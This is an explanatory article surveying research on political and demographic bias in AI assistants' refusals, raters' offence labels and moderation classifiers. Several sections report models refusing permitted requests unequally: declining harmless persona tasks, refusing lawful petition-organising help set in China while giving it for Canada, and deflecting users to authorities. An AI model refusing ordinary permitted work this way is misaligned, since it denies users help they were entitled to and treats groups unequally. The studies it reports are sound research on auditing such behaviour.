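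The rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, counted every answer that takes no position as a refusal, including surveys of the debate, because they don't give users the view they asked for. In 7,500 scripted conversations with six assistants, the user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. By this definition, Google's Gemma refused everyone who asked about abortion. All six assistants agreed with users about pineapple on pizza, so an inability to take sides doesn't explain their restraint on abortion.

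Two models with similar overall refusal rates can differ in how consistently they refuse. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested models on paired requests about international conflicts. GPT-OSS-120B fully refused 21.1% of requests and Qwen3.5-122B refused 22.2%. But GPT-OSS refused one request and not the other in 3.8% of pairs, compared with 18.0% for Qwen.

### Who asks and who is targeted

Conservatives who complain about refusals usually say that assistants refuse them more often than they refuse liberals. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues could test this because they kept the questions the same and varied the user. Their 2,700 user biographies combined a political outlook with a race, gender, age and level of education. The table shows the share of questions that three models refused on the first attempt.

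| Model | Conservative user | Politically neutral user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 13.5% | 7.0% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.6% | 33.3% | 21.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.5% | 11.9% | 16.2% |

All three models refused conservatives more often than liberals, and the two Llama models did so on every topic. Llama 3.1 8B refused conservatives about as often as users who stated no politics, and refused liberals less often. Claude Haiku 5.5, by contrast, refused users more often when they stated any politics, and refused conservatives most often.

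Sycophancy might explain the Llama results. A left-leaning model can please a liberal user by giving its usual answer. With a conservative user, it has to disagree or change that answer, and refusing avoids both. But sycophancy wouldn't explain why Haiku answered neutral users most readily.

Most of the other open-weight models refused less than 1% of the questions, so the pattern is far from universal. Race had no consistent effect across models. Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 5.5 refused White users most often, while Llama 3.1 8B refused Indigenous users most often and White users less often than almost any other group.

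A conservative whom these models refused to answer also lost fairly little, having only asked the model to rate a policy statement. An assistant with a rule against taking sides could reasonably decline such questions from everybody, but it is unfair to answer some people and not others.

Timoneda found the opposite pattern in Claude. On abortion, it took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else. It didn't adopt those users' views but argued with them, and whether that is better or worse treatment than declining to take a position depends on what the user wanted. Grok accommodated conservatives on abortion and gave liberals centrist answers, while OpenAI's GPT agreed with users of every persuasion. The two studies' results for Claude may differ because they used different questions and definitions of refusal, so neither result is enough to show that Claude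 refuses conservatives in general.

In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Chan and colleagues (2024) asked 13 models for 2,200 pieces of material that a British disinformation campaign could use. Many requests named a real member of parliament and a false story, such as an arrest for drug possession, and asked for a tweet complaining about it in the voice of a left-wing or right-wing citizen. Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro refused more than 10% of the requests in any part of the test. All three refused more often when asked to write in a right-wing voice, and when the story was about a Labour politician rather than a Conservative, or a woman rather than a man. They refused most often when the story was about a Labour woman and least often when it was about a Conservative man.

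Both findings favour the left, because a refusal disadvantages whoever wanted the text and protects whoever the text would have hurt. Declining to write as a right-winger therefore disadvantages the right, and declining to smear a Labour politician protects Labour. Simply counting refusals by side could wrongly suggest that the two results cancel out.

The study is weak evidence about how assistants treat ordinary users, because most of its requests should have been refused whichever side they favored. But some were harmless on their own, such as a request to write a Twitter biography for a right-wing resident of a particular town. The models that refused to write disinformation also refused to answer some honest questions about elections. All 13 models the study tested are now obsolete.

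Some refusals don't clearly favour either side. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models to predict how favourably Americans viewed the 2024 presidential candidates. Claude 3 Haiku refused to do so for Kamala Harris, with the stated aim of avoiding partisan predictions, but not for Donald Trump. The missing prediction could have been either favourable or unfavourable to Harris.

### Abuse aimed at different groups

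If the narrower argument for a left-wing tilt is right, assistants will protect groups that liberals consider especially vulnerable more than other groups. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested something close to this. Khorramrouz and Levy inserted each of 41 groups into 800 requests for abusive or prejudiced text and sent the resulting 32,800 requests to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

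On average, the models refused most often when the target was transgender people, Jews, Muslims or Mexicans, and less often when it was men, Christians, Americans or heterosexuals. When a request combined two identities, such as a nationality that usually led to refusals and a gender that usually didn't, the refusal rate generally stayed close to that of the identity with more refusals.

This roughly fits the argument, though it is inconsistent with a written rule like OpenAI's. Some details fit the argument less well. Women received about as little protection as men, and Taoists, whom few people would call a powerful majority, received the least of any religion. GPT-4o showed no significant difference between genders, so a company can evidently train a model without one.

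A history of persecution may explain part of the pattern better than politics does. A request to blame Jews for the world's wars repeats a conspiracy theory that has helped get people killed, while the same request about Taoists is merely strange. A model that refuses requests based on their likely harm would refuse the first more often. This explanation is weaker for requests to call a group lazy or unfit for a job, which are insulting whoever the target is.

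Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, studied requests that there was no good reason to refuse. They asked 16 small and medium-sized open models how a particular kind of person, such as a Muslim or a man, would classify a text. The named person was neither the user nor the target of an attack. One task involved logic, and the others involved judging whether a text was polite or offensive.

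Across the politeness and offensiveness tasks, the models refused an average of 14.7% of requests that mentioned a Black person and 12.3% of those that mentioned a White person. The rates were about 8% for Muslims and transgender people, 5.6% for Christians and 4.3% for men. The refusals look more like a response to any mention of race than an effort to protect vulnerable groups. If protection were the main reason, the rate for White people should have been among the lowest.

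Refusal rates depended most on the model, then on the task, and then on the persona. Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the offensiveness requests, while the much newer Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%. The first generation of Google's Gemma refused almost none, but one second-generation model refused 13%. An audit of a single model can therefore find a large demographic gap or none, depending on which model it tests.

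### Refusals that protect a state

A default can also protect people who hold power. For *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote lawful, nonviolent requests that a citizen might make about 18 political issues. Some asked for help organising other people, for example in a petition or a strike, and others only for help with research or writing. Half supported the government's policy and half opposed it. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, that differed only in the names of the cities and the government.

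Four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set abroad and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. One of them, Kimi K2.6, offered a framework for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but declined to do so for Chinese cities and directed the user to official channels.

These models refused 53.7% of requests to organise in the government's favour, compared with 41.7% of requests that criticised it without organising anyone, so they weren't simply protecting the government from criticism. Research on Chinese internet censorship has found that censors also target organising more than criticism, because a government can tolerate some complaints more easily than crowds it didn't assemble. The models still refused far more criticism than that research would suggest. Three of the four could tell criticism from organising when the researchers asked them to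 classify the requests, so the refusals weren't due to confusion between the two.

The four American models refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and almost none of the others. Organising against the government raised their refusals about three times as much as organising in support of it. The models may have refused because the user could go to prison for taking the advice. The same refusal can protect a citizen or a state, and its text alone may not show which.

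Liu and colleagues could not determine whether Chinese regulation caused the difference, since the Chinese and American models also differ in training data and much else. Their results show that a simple comparison of refusal rates can miss such a difference. When they compared the two countries' models on harmful political and non-political requests, the Chinese models' extra caution about politics was not distinguishable from chance. The pattern became clear only when they swapped the place names.

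In Chinese, the models replaced many outright refusals with deflections, such as heavily qualified advice or a pointer to the authorities. Deflections made up 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. An audit that counted only phrases like "I can't help with that" as refusals would have recorded many of these deflections as cooperation.

### When a refusal counts as a fair answer

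Many bias studies discard refusals before scoring because an answer such as "I can't assist with that" contains nothing to score. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) examined what this step removes. They asked three small models how they would feel about situations such as renting a room to, or working with, someone who had a mental health condition. The person was American in half the prompts and North Korean in the rest.

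Gemma 3 and Mistral never refused. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 2.15. In a second set of prompts, about what should be done in matters such as housing assistance, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 1.76.

The researchers then put the refusals back and scored all the responses with seven common tools, including word lists, a toxicity classifier and language models used as judges. None of the tools detected the unequal refusals, and several made the treatment of North Koreans look better than it had when the refusals were left out.

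The arithmetic explains why. Let $B_N$ and $B_A$ be the shares of completed answers about North Koreans and Americans that a tool flags as biased, and $R_N$ and $R_A$ the shares of prompts that the models refuse. If the researchers discard refusals, they report $B_N/B_A$, which contains no information about how often anyone was refused. If they keep the refusals and the tool scores each one as unbiased, they report

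$$\frac{B_N}{B_A}\times\frac{1-R_N}{1-R_A}$$

The second fraction falls as the models refuse more prompts about North Koreans, so a model that refused all of them would appear to have no bias against North Koreans. Across all three models, 43 of 180 responses about North Koreans and 20 of 180 about Americans were refusals, which makes the fraction 0.86. When Llama 3.1 was the judge, it flagged completed answers about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as those about Americans. The formula predicts that including refusals would lower this ratio to 2.04. The measured ratio was 2.03, although the judge did flag a few refusals.

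On the second set of prompts, one word list's score fell from 0.98 (about equal bias for the two groups) to 0.81 (less bias in the answers about North Koreans), even though Llama had refused nearly all of those prompts. Another word list seemed to detect the problem, but only because it included "can", which matched "I can't".

A more capable judge wouldn't solve this problem, because detecting unequal refusal requires comparing how often the models refused for each group. The Llama judge read only one answer at a time. In ten cases it did criticize a refusal as unequal service, but it made the same criticism of refusals about Americans.

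Kashif and colleagues therefore recommend that audits report both how often a model refuses for each group and how biased its completed answers are. They also suggest a separate category for answers that open with a disclaimer. Llama refused less often to answer about Americans, but it and the other models added disclaimers more often to answers about them, so counting disclaimers as refusals would have obscured the difference in Llama's refusal rates.

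Political audits need the same two figures. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* excluded four models that refused more than a quarter of a Swiss questionnaire, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused 83.6%. Excluding them was sensible for measuring political positions, but it leaves out some of the most cautious models, which matter to readers who want to know how assistants treat political questions. Audits should also break down refusal rates for political requests by both the user's politics and the target's. Otherwise, refusals that protect one side can be mistaken for refusals that burden it.

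Refusal counts can be wrong even when the categories are right. A filter that looked only for a straight apostrophe in "can't" counted twenty of Llama's refusals about North Koreans as ordinary answers because they used a curly one. That error would have lowered the ratio on the second set of prompts from 1.76 to 1.15.

These refusals all came from one small model given prompts designed to provoke bias, so they don't show how common the problem is. Llama's refusals may also reflect sanctions on North Korea rather than bias against its people. The scoring error would be the same either way, because it depends only on a model refusing one group more often than another.

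## Surveys of what different people find offensive

A company that wants its assistant to avoid offending people has to rely on somebody's judgement of what is offensive. Opinion surveys show how much Americans differ in these judgements, and studies of raters show which differences appear in the labels that developers use to train AI systems.

### Whether people take offence too easily

Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of offensive speech aren’t necessarily clear-cut* (2024) reports on a survey of 8,709 US adults. The table shows how many called each of two things a major problem for the country. The figures for each party include people who lean towards it.

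| Group | People being too easily offended | People saying very offensive things |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 62% | 47% |
| Republicans | 80% | 34% |
| Democrats | 45% | 59% |
| White adults | 65% | 42% |
| Hispanic adults | 59% | 55% |
| Asian adults | 59% | 58% |
| Black adults | 50% | 63% |
| Men | 62% | 40% |
| Women | 63% | 54% |

About a third of adults, and similar shares of each party, called both offensive speech and oversensitivity major problems. These people could reasonably object both to an assistant that insults them and to one that lectures them. The parties differed most in how many people called only one of the two a major problem. Half of Republicans, compared with 12% of Democrats, said this of oversensitivity but not of offensive speech.

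Views on offensive speech differed within each party. Among Republicans, 43% of women called it a major problem, compared with 27% of men. Among Democrats, 67% of Black respondents did, compared with 54% of White respondents.

Young adults do not especially favor protecting people from offense. The World Economic Forum's *US teens and adults hold different views on online speech, study finds* (2022) reproduces Pew Research Center figures showing that 62% of adults under 30 said people take offensive content online too seriously. An older Pew survey found that 70% of Democrats aged 65 and over wanted people to take more care not to offend, compared with 56% of Democrats under 30.

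### Which statements offend whom

General attitudes toward offensive speech don't show which statements an assistant should avoid. For its *2017 Free Speech and Tolerance Survey*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asked 2,300 Americans whether particular statements were hateful, offensive but not hateful, or neither. The survey is nine years old, so its percentages are out of date, but few later polls have compared so many statements.

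| Statement | Answers counted | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality is a sin | Hateful or offensive | 90% | 47% |
| Women should not fight in combat roles | Hateful or offensive | 87% | 47% |
| Illegal immigrants should be deported | Hateful or offensive | 80% | 36% |
| Transgender people have a mental disorder | Hateful | 59% | 17% |
| All white people are racist | Hateful | 35% | 44% |
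| America is an evil country | Hateful | 29% | 39% |
| The police are racist | Hateful | 17% | 39% |

Two of the statements that most liberals found hateful or offensive, on deportation and women in combat, are ordinary policy positions. An assistant that avoided whatever liberals found offensive would therefore have trouble stating some conservative policies. Conservatives also found some statements offensive, but they were less inclined to use the word "hateful", and no statement in the survey was hateful to a majority of them. Even for racial slurs, only 43% of conservatives chose "hateful", compared with 81% of liberals. A company that asks raters to mark "hate" will therefore record less of what bothers conservatives than one that asks them to mark "offence".

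Conservatives reacted more strongly to insults to national symbols. According to the Cato Institute, 72% of Republicans wanted a law against burning or desecrating the American flag, while 53% of Democrats opposed one. Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to say that American football players should be fired for refusing to stand for the national anthem (65% compared with 19%).

Religious offence doesn't divide the parties in the same way. In the survey, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say that a campus speaker who calls all Christians backward and brainwashed should not be allowed. That isn't quite blasphemy, since the speaker insults believers rather than God or scripture. Conservatives might react differently to someone burning a Bible, because Womick and colleagues found that they see the Bible as more vulnerable than liberals do. Attitudes to sexual speech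 also vary with religious practice. Among regular churchgoers, 52% would have banned sexually explicit statements in public, while 63% of people who never attend church opposed a ban.

The survey's results are also a reason to doubt anyone who speaks for a whole minority. Most Black and Latino respondents were not offended by most of the remarks in the survey that universities advise people to avoid as subtle slights against minorities. For example, 71% of Black respondents and 80% of Latino respondents had no objection to "I don't notice people's race." An assistant trained on that advice would avoid phrases that don't bother most of the people the advice was meant to protect.

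### Whether both sides are equally intolerant

A study that asks only about groups conservatives dislike will make conservatives look less tolerant than liberals. In 2014 the psychologist Mark Brandt and colleagues argued that liberals and conservatives are similarly intolerant of the groups they each see as opponents.

A later poll by FIRE, an American free speech organisation, applied much the same idea to speech. As FIRE's *First National Speech Index shows a mixed bag for free speech* describes, 1,000 adults chose the most offensive idea from a list in January 2024 and then said how they would treat someone who had expressed it. Democrats most often chose the claim that the January 6th attack on the US Capitol was a peaceful protest (21%), and Republicans the claim that all whites are racist oppressors (25%). Yet they treated their chosen speakers almost identically:

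- 71% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans opposed letting the person teach at the local college.
- 45% of each party supported removing the person's book from the public library.
- 30% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans supported the person being fired.

Mutz (2023), in *Freedom of Speech in the Post-Floyd Era*, used a measure designed to capture intolerance on both the left and the right, and found that Democrats were less tolerant than Republicans of speech they disliked. The people who wanted to restrict free speech overwhelmingly had right-leaning groups in mind, especially racist ones. The pattern also held for groups that weren't racist, so objections to racism alone can't explain it.

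These results can be compatible. FIRE's poll had each respondent choose one offensive idea, so it couldn't show whether one party objects to more ideas than the other. In the Cato survey, Democrats were about 15 to 30 percentage points more likely than Republicans to want each of eight controversial speakers kept off campus, including one who says all white people are racist. So the two sides may be equally harsh towards what they find most offensive, while Democrats want to restrict a wider range of speech. If so, a company that removes whatever a large enough group wants removed will act on Democrats' objections more often than Republicans'.

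### The people who label text

Developers pay raters to label examples, which they can use to train an assistant or a moderation classifier. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tested how raters' beliefs affect such labels. In one experiment, 641 Americans each rated the same 15 posts, of which five were anti-Black, five were in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans) and five contained swear words. In another, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters for each post.

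Conservative raters found the anti-Black posts less offensive than liberal raters did, with a correlation of −0.37 between conservatism and the ratings. The correlation was stronger, at −0.51, for a scale of racist beliefs. That scale counts denial of racial inequality as well as resentment of minorities, so it may partly measure ordinary conservative opinion. The posts also varied in severity. One read "Where is white history month?", which some raters may have taken as a political complaint.

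The pattern reversed for swearing, which conservatives rated as more offensive (0.17). In the larger set of posts, conservatives also rated those in African American English as more offensive and more racist, although the associations were weak and some of those posts contained swear words or slurs. Black and White raters did not differ significantly in their ratings of posts in the dialect.

Liberal raters would therefore produce an assistant that is stricter about race and more relaxed about swearing. Sap and colleagues note that the makers of some earlier datasets deliberately chose raters for their liberal views. This supports the conservative complaint about those datasets, but not about every assistant.

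For a much larger study, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) had 17,280 Americans rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan, with five raters per comment. The raters disagreed to some extent on 85% of the comments, partly because the researchers had deliberately included more comments likely to divide people.

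The researchers then estimated how each characteristic changes the odds that a rater calls a comment at least moderately toxic, holding the others constant.

| Rater | Compared with | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Religion is very important to them | Religion is not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 |
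| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.24 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 |
| Conservative | Liberal | 1.02 (not significant) |

If a rater who considers religion unimportant has a 30% chance of calling a comment toxic, an otherwise similar rater who considers religion very important has a 44% chance. Ratings from devout people and from LGBTQ+ people would both make an assistant more cautious, though few people consider the two groups political allies.

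Although the difference between conservatives and liberals was negligible, they may object to different comments. The opposite reactions that Sap and colleagues found could cancel out across a varied collection. Controlling for religion may also remove part of the political difference, since conservatives tend to be more religious. Younger raters called more comments toxic than middle-aged ones did, although young adults tell pollsters that people take offensive content too seriously, so surveys about offence in general are evidently a poor guide to how people label actual text.

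### Labels for conversations with AI

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports safety ratings of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. A diverse group of 123 Americans rated all the conversations, and the researchers kept the ratings of 104 after removing careless work. In-house safety experts disagreed with the majority of these raters on 34% of the conversations. The experts called 30% of the conversations unsafe when the majority considered them safe, and the reverse happened for 4%.

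The company's own experts were much stricter than the public sample. The researchers did not report raters' politics, so nobody can tell which side the extra strictness favours. A rater counted as calling a conversation unsafe if they answered yes to any of 16 questions, one of which covered engaging with a controversial topic. Labels made this way could teach a model to avoid politics even when nobody is offended.

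*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) records 8,011 conversations between 21 models and 1,500 participants born in 75 countries, who chose their own subjects and rated the answers from 1 to 100. Participants agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average importance scores of 86 to 89. Their scores for how important it was that a model reflect their values averaged 54 and varied widely. Developers who train on such ratings have to combine the preferences of people who want an assistant to share their values and people who don't care whether it does.

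More recent studies find that politics has a smaller and less predictable effect than the argument about left-wing raters suggests. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings from 1,095 Americans and Germans of conversations about gender, a subject on which one would expect political differences. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, but politics had no significant effect on toxicity ratings. However, conservatives rated the answers as about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did.

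In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system, most of them borderline. Liberals gave slightly lower ratings than conservatives. Raters' characteristics explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, while features of the requests explained 27.3%. Many of the requests involved dangers such as crime and self-harm, so the result is weak evidence about offensive opinions. But it suggests that liberal raters would not make an assistant more cautious about everything.

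Averages can also hide differences within a political camp. In one dataset that *Who and What?* (2026) analyses, no rater characteristic reliably affected offensiveness ratings on its own, but age and ideology did in combination. Older raters gave lower ratings than younger ones among conservatives, but higher ratings among liberals. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that raters' ethnicity helps explain polarised labels in every dataset it tests except the one from Sap and colleagues.

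### How a majority vote turns opinions into a label

Most datasets give each text a single label. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counts 48 that use a simple majority vote and nine that discard texts on which raters disagreed. More than half give no information about who the raters were, and only three report the raters' politics.

In a hypothetical vote, seven liberals and three conservatives judge whether two posts are offensive. One post says that the police are racist, and only the three conservatives find it offensive. The other says that homosexuality is a sin, and only the seven liberals find it offensive. Under majority rule, only the post about homosexuality is labeled offensive.

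| Raters | Votes that the police post is offensive | Label | Votes that the homosexuality post is offensive | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 liberals, 3 conservatives | 3 of 10 | Acceptable | 7 of 10 | Offensive |
| 3 liberals, 7 conservatives | 7 of 10 | Offensive | 3 of 10 | Acceptable |

The first group's "acceptable" label doesn't show that every conservative objected to the post about the police. Reversing the mix of raters reverses both labels, even though no one's opinion has changed.

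Real groups are less united, which has a less obvious consequence. Suppose a large pool contains only liberals and conservatives, who judge the statement that illegal immigrants should be deported as they did in the Cato survey. If $m$ is the share of liberals, a majority will call the statement hateful or offensive when

$$0.80m + 0.36(1-m) > 0.50$$

The pool would label the statement offensive once liberals make up about 32% of it. Recruiting equal numbers of liberals and conservatives therefore doesn't guarantee a neutral label. A balanced pool would still label this statement offensive, because liberals are more united in finding it offensive than conservatives are in finding it acceptable.

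Close votes are common. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that raters disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts in *HateXplain*, a collection of posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. In a separate test set, raters disagreed most about posts that ended up labelled "offensive", the label most relevant to an inoffensive default. They disagreed on 67.9% of these posts, compared with 35.5% of those labelled "normal".

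Developers can instead preserve the disagreement among raters. When Ali and colleagues trained models on toxicity ratings, keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.158 for majority votes. Having more training examples could explain part of the advantage, but averaging the ratings achieved 0.229 even though it leaves only one label per answer, as majority voting does. An average at least reflects a minority's objection, but the weight of that objection still depends on how many members of the minority the company hired.

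## Toxicity and moderation classifiers

Developers also use labelled text to train moderation classifiers, which can block a request or an answer regardless of how the assistant would have responded. Researchers who study minorities complain that these classifiers flag harmless text about gay, Black or Muslim people. Conservatives complain that they flag insults to some groups but allow the same insults to others. Both complaints are based on real measurements, which differ less than the complaints do.

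### From text to score to block

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier. The company took a small GPT model, swapped its final layer, which predicts the next word, for eight outputs, and trained it on labelled examples. Each output gives a score from 0 to 1 for one category, such as hate or violence.

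A classifier only scores text, so a developer has to choose the threshold for blocking it. The developer might delete everything above 0.80, or delete only the worst texts and have a person review borderline ones. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also blocks more acceptable text.

Because abuse is rare, most of a filter's flags can be wrong even if it flags only a small share of harmless texts. In a random sample of OpenAI's traffic, 0.17% of texts were hateful. Suppose a filter catches 80% of hateful texts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. At that rate, out of 100,000 texts, it would correctly flag 136 and wrongly flag 998, so nearly nine in ten flags would be mistakes.

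Moderation classifiers make more mistakes on some kinds of text than others, because a classifier learns whatever patterns predict the labels in its training examples, and the name of a group is often the easiest pattern to learn. Of the 21 examples in OpenAI's training data that contained the phrase "all immigrants", 17 were hateful, and the classifier sometimes predicted hate from those two words alone. Earlier versions also classified "black women." as hateful with high confidence. They gave high hate scores to texts containing a hashtag symbol, probably because many of the hateful examples were tweets.

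OpenAI tried to break the correlation with sentence templates such as "[subject] is selfish". The sentence counted as hateful if the subject was a group of people and safe if it was an object, such as a black blanket. The classifier therefore couldn't predict the label from the group's name or the insult alone. Adding 69,000 of these examples raised its score on a standard accuracy measure for hate from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect. But Markov and colleagues acknowledge that the bias remained, and that the word "gay" could still raise the hate score and "her" could still raise the score for sexual content.

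### Counting errors by group

To check a classifier for this kind of bias, researchers calculate a false positive rate and a false negative rate for the texts about each group $g$:

$$\text{FPR}_g=\frac{\text{acceptable texts flagged}}{\text{all acceptable texts}}\qquad \text{FNR}_g=\frac{\text{abusive texts missed}}{\text{all abusive texts}}$$

An example with invented numbers shows how the two rates are connected. A website receives 1,000 posts about Muslims and 1,000 about Christians. In each set, 900 posts are acceptable and 100 are abusive. The site's classifier scores the two sets alike, except that it has learned a shortcut that adds 0.10 to the score of any post mentioning Muslims.

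| Threshold (invented figures) | Acceptable posts blocked: Muslims | Acceptable posts blocked: Christians | Abuse missed: Muslims | Abuse missed: Christians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 for both | 90 (10%) | 18 (2%) | 15 (15%) | 30 (30%) |
| 0.90 for Muslims, 0.80 for Christians | 18 (2%) | 18 (2%) | 30 (30%) | 30 (30%) |
| 0.80 for Muslims, 0.70 for Christians | 90 (10%) | 90 (10%) | 15 (15%) | 15 (15%) |
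| 0.90 for both | 18 (2%) | 4 (0.4%) | 30 (30%) | 50 (50%) |

With a single threshold of 0.80, the site blocks acceptable posts about Muslims five times as often as acceptable posts about Christians, and it misses twice as much abuse of Christians as of Muslims. Critics will call the filter biased against Muslims if they count wrongful blocks and biased in favour of Muslims if they count missed abuse, although the same shortcut causes both gaps.

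Raising the threshold to 0.90 for posts about Muslims equalises the rate of wrongful blocks and lets through 72 more acceptable posts, but also 15 more abusive ones. Lowering it to 0.70 for posts about Christians also equalises the rate and catches 15 more abusive posts, but blocks 72 more acceptable ones. A site could avoid having different rules for different religions by using 0.90 for everyone. It would then miss 35 more abusive posts, and acceptable posts about Muslims would still be more than four times as likely to be blocked as those about Christians. Real classifiers' errors rarely follow such a regular pattern, so equalising one error rate usually leaves the other unequal.

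Because these gaps depend on the threshold, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposed measures that don't need one. They worked at Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google's parent company that makes Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave a conversation. The new measures use the AUC, which is the probability that a random abusive text scores higher than a random acceptable one:

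- The subgroup AUC compares abusive and acceptable texts that all mention the group. If it is low, the classifier has trouble telling them apart.
- The BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares acceptable texts that mention the group with abusive texts that don't. A low value warns of wrongful flags.
- The BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares abusive texts that mention the group with acceptable texts that don't. A low value warns of missed abuse.

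All three can miss a shortcut that raises a group's scores without lifting acceptable texts above abusive ones. To detect that, Borkan and colleagues compare abusive texts with other abusive texts, using the average equality gap:

$$\text{AEG}=\frac{1}{2}-P(\text{a text about others scores higher than a text about the group})$$

The gap is 0 if neither kind of text tends to score higher, and 0.5 if the texts about the group always score higher. A second version compares acceptable texts with each other. All these measures treat the labels as correct, so they carry over any slant in the raters' judgements.

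### What researchers found before 2024

Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw drew attention to the problem in 2018, when they showed that a toxicity classifier gave high scores to harmless sentences containing words such as "gay". They tested it with artificial sentences that differed only in the identity word, and they reduced the bias by adding harmless examples of those words to the training data. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, lists the measures that came out of this work. One of them, the false positive equality difference, adds up how far the rate for each identity term $t$ is from the overall rate:

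$$\text{FPED}=\sum_t |\text{FPR}-\text{FPR}_t|$$

Two studies from 2019 found a similar problem with dialect. Maarten Sap and colleagues showed that features of African American English correlated with labels of offensiveness in the training data, and that classifiers learned this correlation. Thomas Davidson and colleagues found that classifiers trained on collections of tweets flagged tweets in African American English more often than tweets in standard English. Such errors put people at a disadvantage because of how they write, even if they never mention a group.

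Language models can inherit these errors. In 2021 Albert Xu and colleagues reported that methods for making a model less toxic also made it worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minorities. The same year, Jesse Dodge and colleagues found that the blocklist used to clean the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus was especially likely to remove documents mentioning gay and lesbian people, many of which were neither sexual nor offensive. The blocklist filters out text based on words that often appear in unwanted text, much like a classifier that has learned a shortcut.

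Later work identified more affected groups. USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) describes research in which classifiers were more likely to wrongly label tweets from non-binary users as toxic and gave higher toxicity scores to less well represented gender groups.

### Five commercial services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested whether companies had since fixed these well-known problems. Between March and August 2024, the researchers sent about five million queries to Perspective API, services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and OpenAI's moderation service, which also filters hate speech in ChatGPT.

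They used four collections of labelled text. The table shows results for HateXplain, whose posts are short and mostly explicit, and for the Social Bias Inference Corpus, where the hate is often implied.

| Service | Explicit: wrongly flagged | Explicit: missed | Implied: wrongly flagged | Implied: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44% | 20% | 13% | 25% |
| Google | 77% | 4% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 61% | 10% | 32% | 42% |
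| OpenAI | 41% | 9% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective API | 42% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

All five services flagged far too many acceptable posts in the explicit collection and missed more hate in the other. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of implied hate, Perspective API wrongly flagged 1% of acceptable sentences but missed 75% of hateful ones. It did much better on Civil Comments, with 3% wrongly flagged and 21% missed, but that collection was published by Jigsaw, which also makes Perspective API.

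Ordinary users won't encounter error rates this high, because the collections are full of hateful posts and acceptable posts that resemble them. Comparisons between groups are more informative. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jews, although only half of the 400 were hateful.

In a second experiment, Hartmann and colleagues took nearly 35,000 sentences and swapped the word for a minority with the word for the corresponding majority. Most minority words produced higher scores than the majority words. The effect was strongest for gay people. The word "gay" raised scores by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for the label "LGBTQ+". Words for Latinos, however, mostly scored lower than words for White people. OpenAI's service had the smallest differences overall.

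The training data probably explain much of this. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences that contained one of these neutral minority words were hate speech, so a classifier that flagged all of them would usually be right. Companies don't disclose their training data, but if theirs are similar, flagging these words would improve a classifier's accuracy in training but lead it to wrongly flag people who are writing about themselves.

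In the third experiment, the researchers looked for the words responsible by hiding words one after another and measuring how the score changed. They then read 928 of the wrongful flags and 1,086 of the misses. Counter-speech, which condemns hate and often quotes it, made up 6% to 9% of the wrongful flags, depending on the service. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use for themselves, made up 10% of OpenAI's wrongful flags, 6% of Amazon's and none of Google's or Perspective's.

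Neutral or descriptive sentences that mention a group were a bigger problem, accounting for 22% (Perspective API) to 53% (Google) of wrongful flags. The paper's summary emphasises reclaimed slurs and counter-speech, which are more striking but less typical examples. The shares depend on how much of each kind of speech the collections contain.

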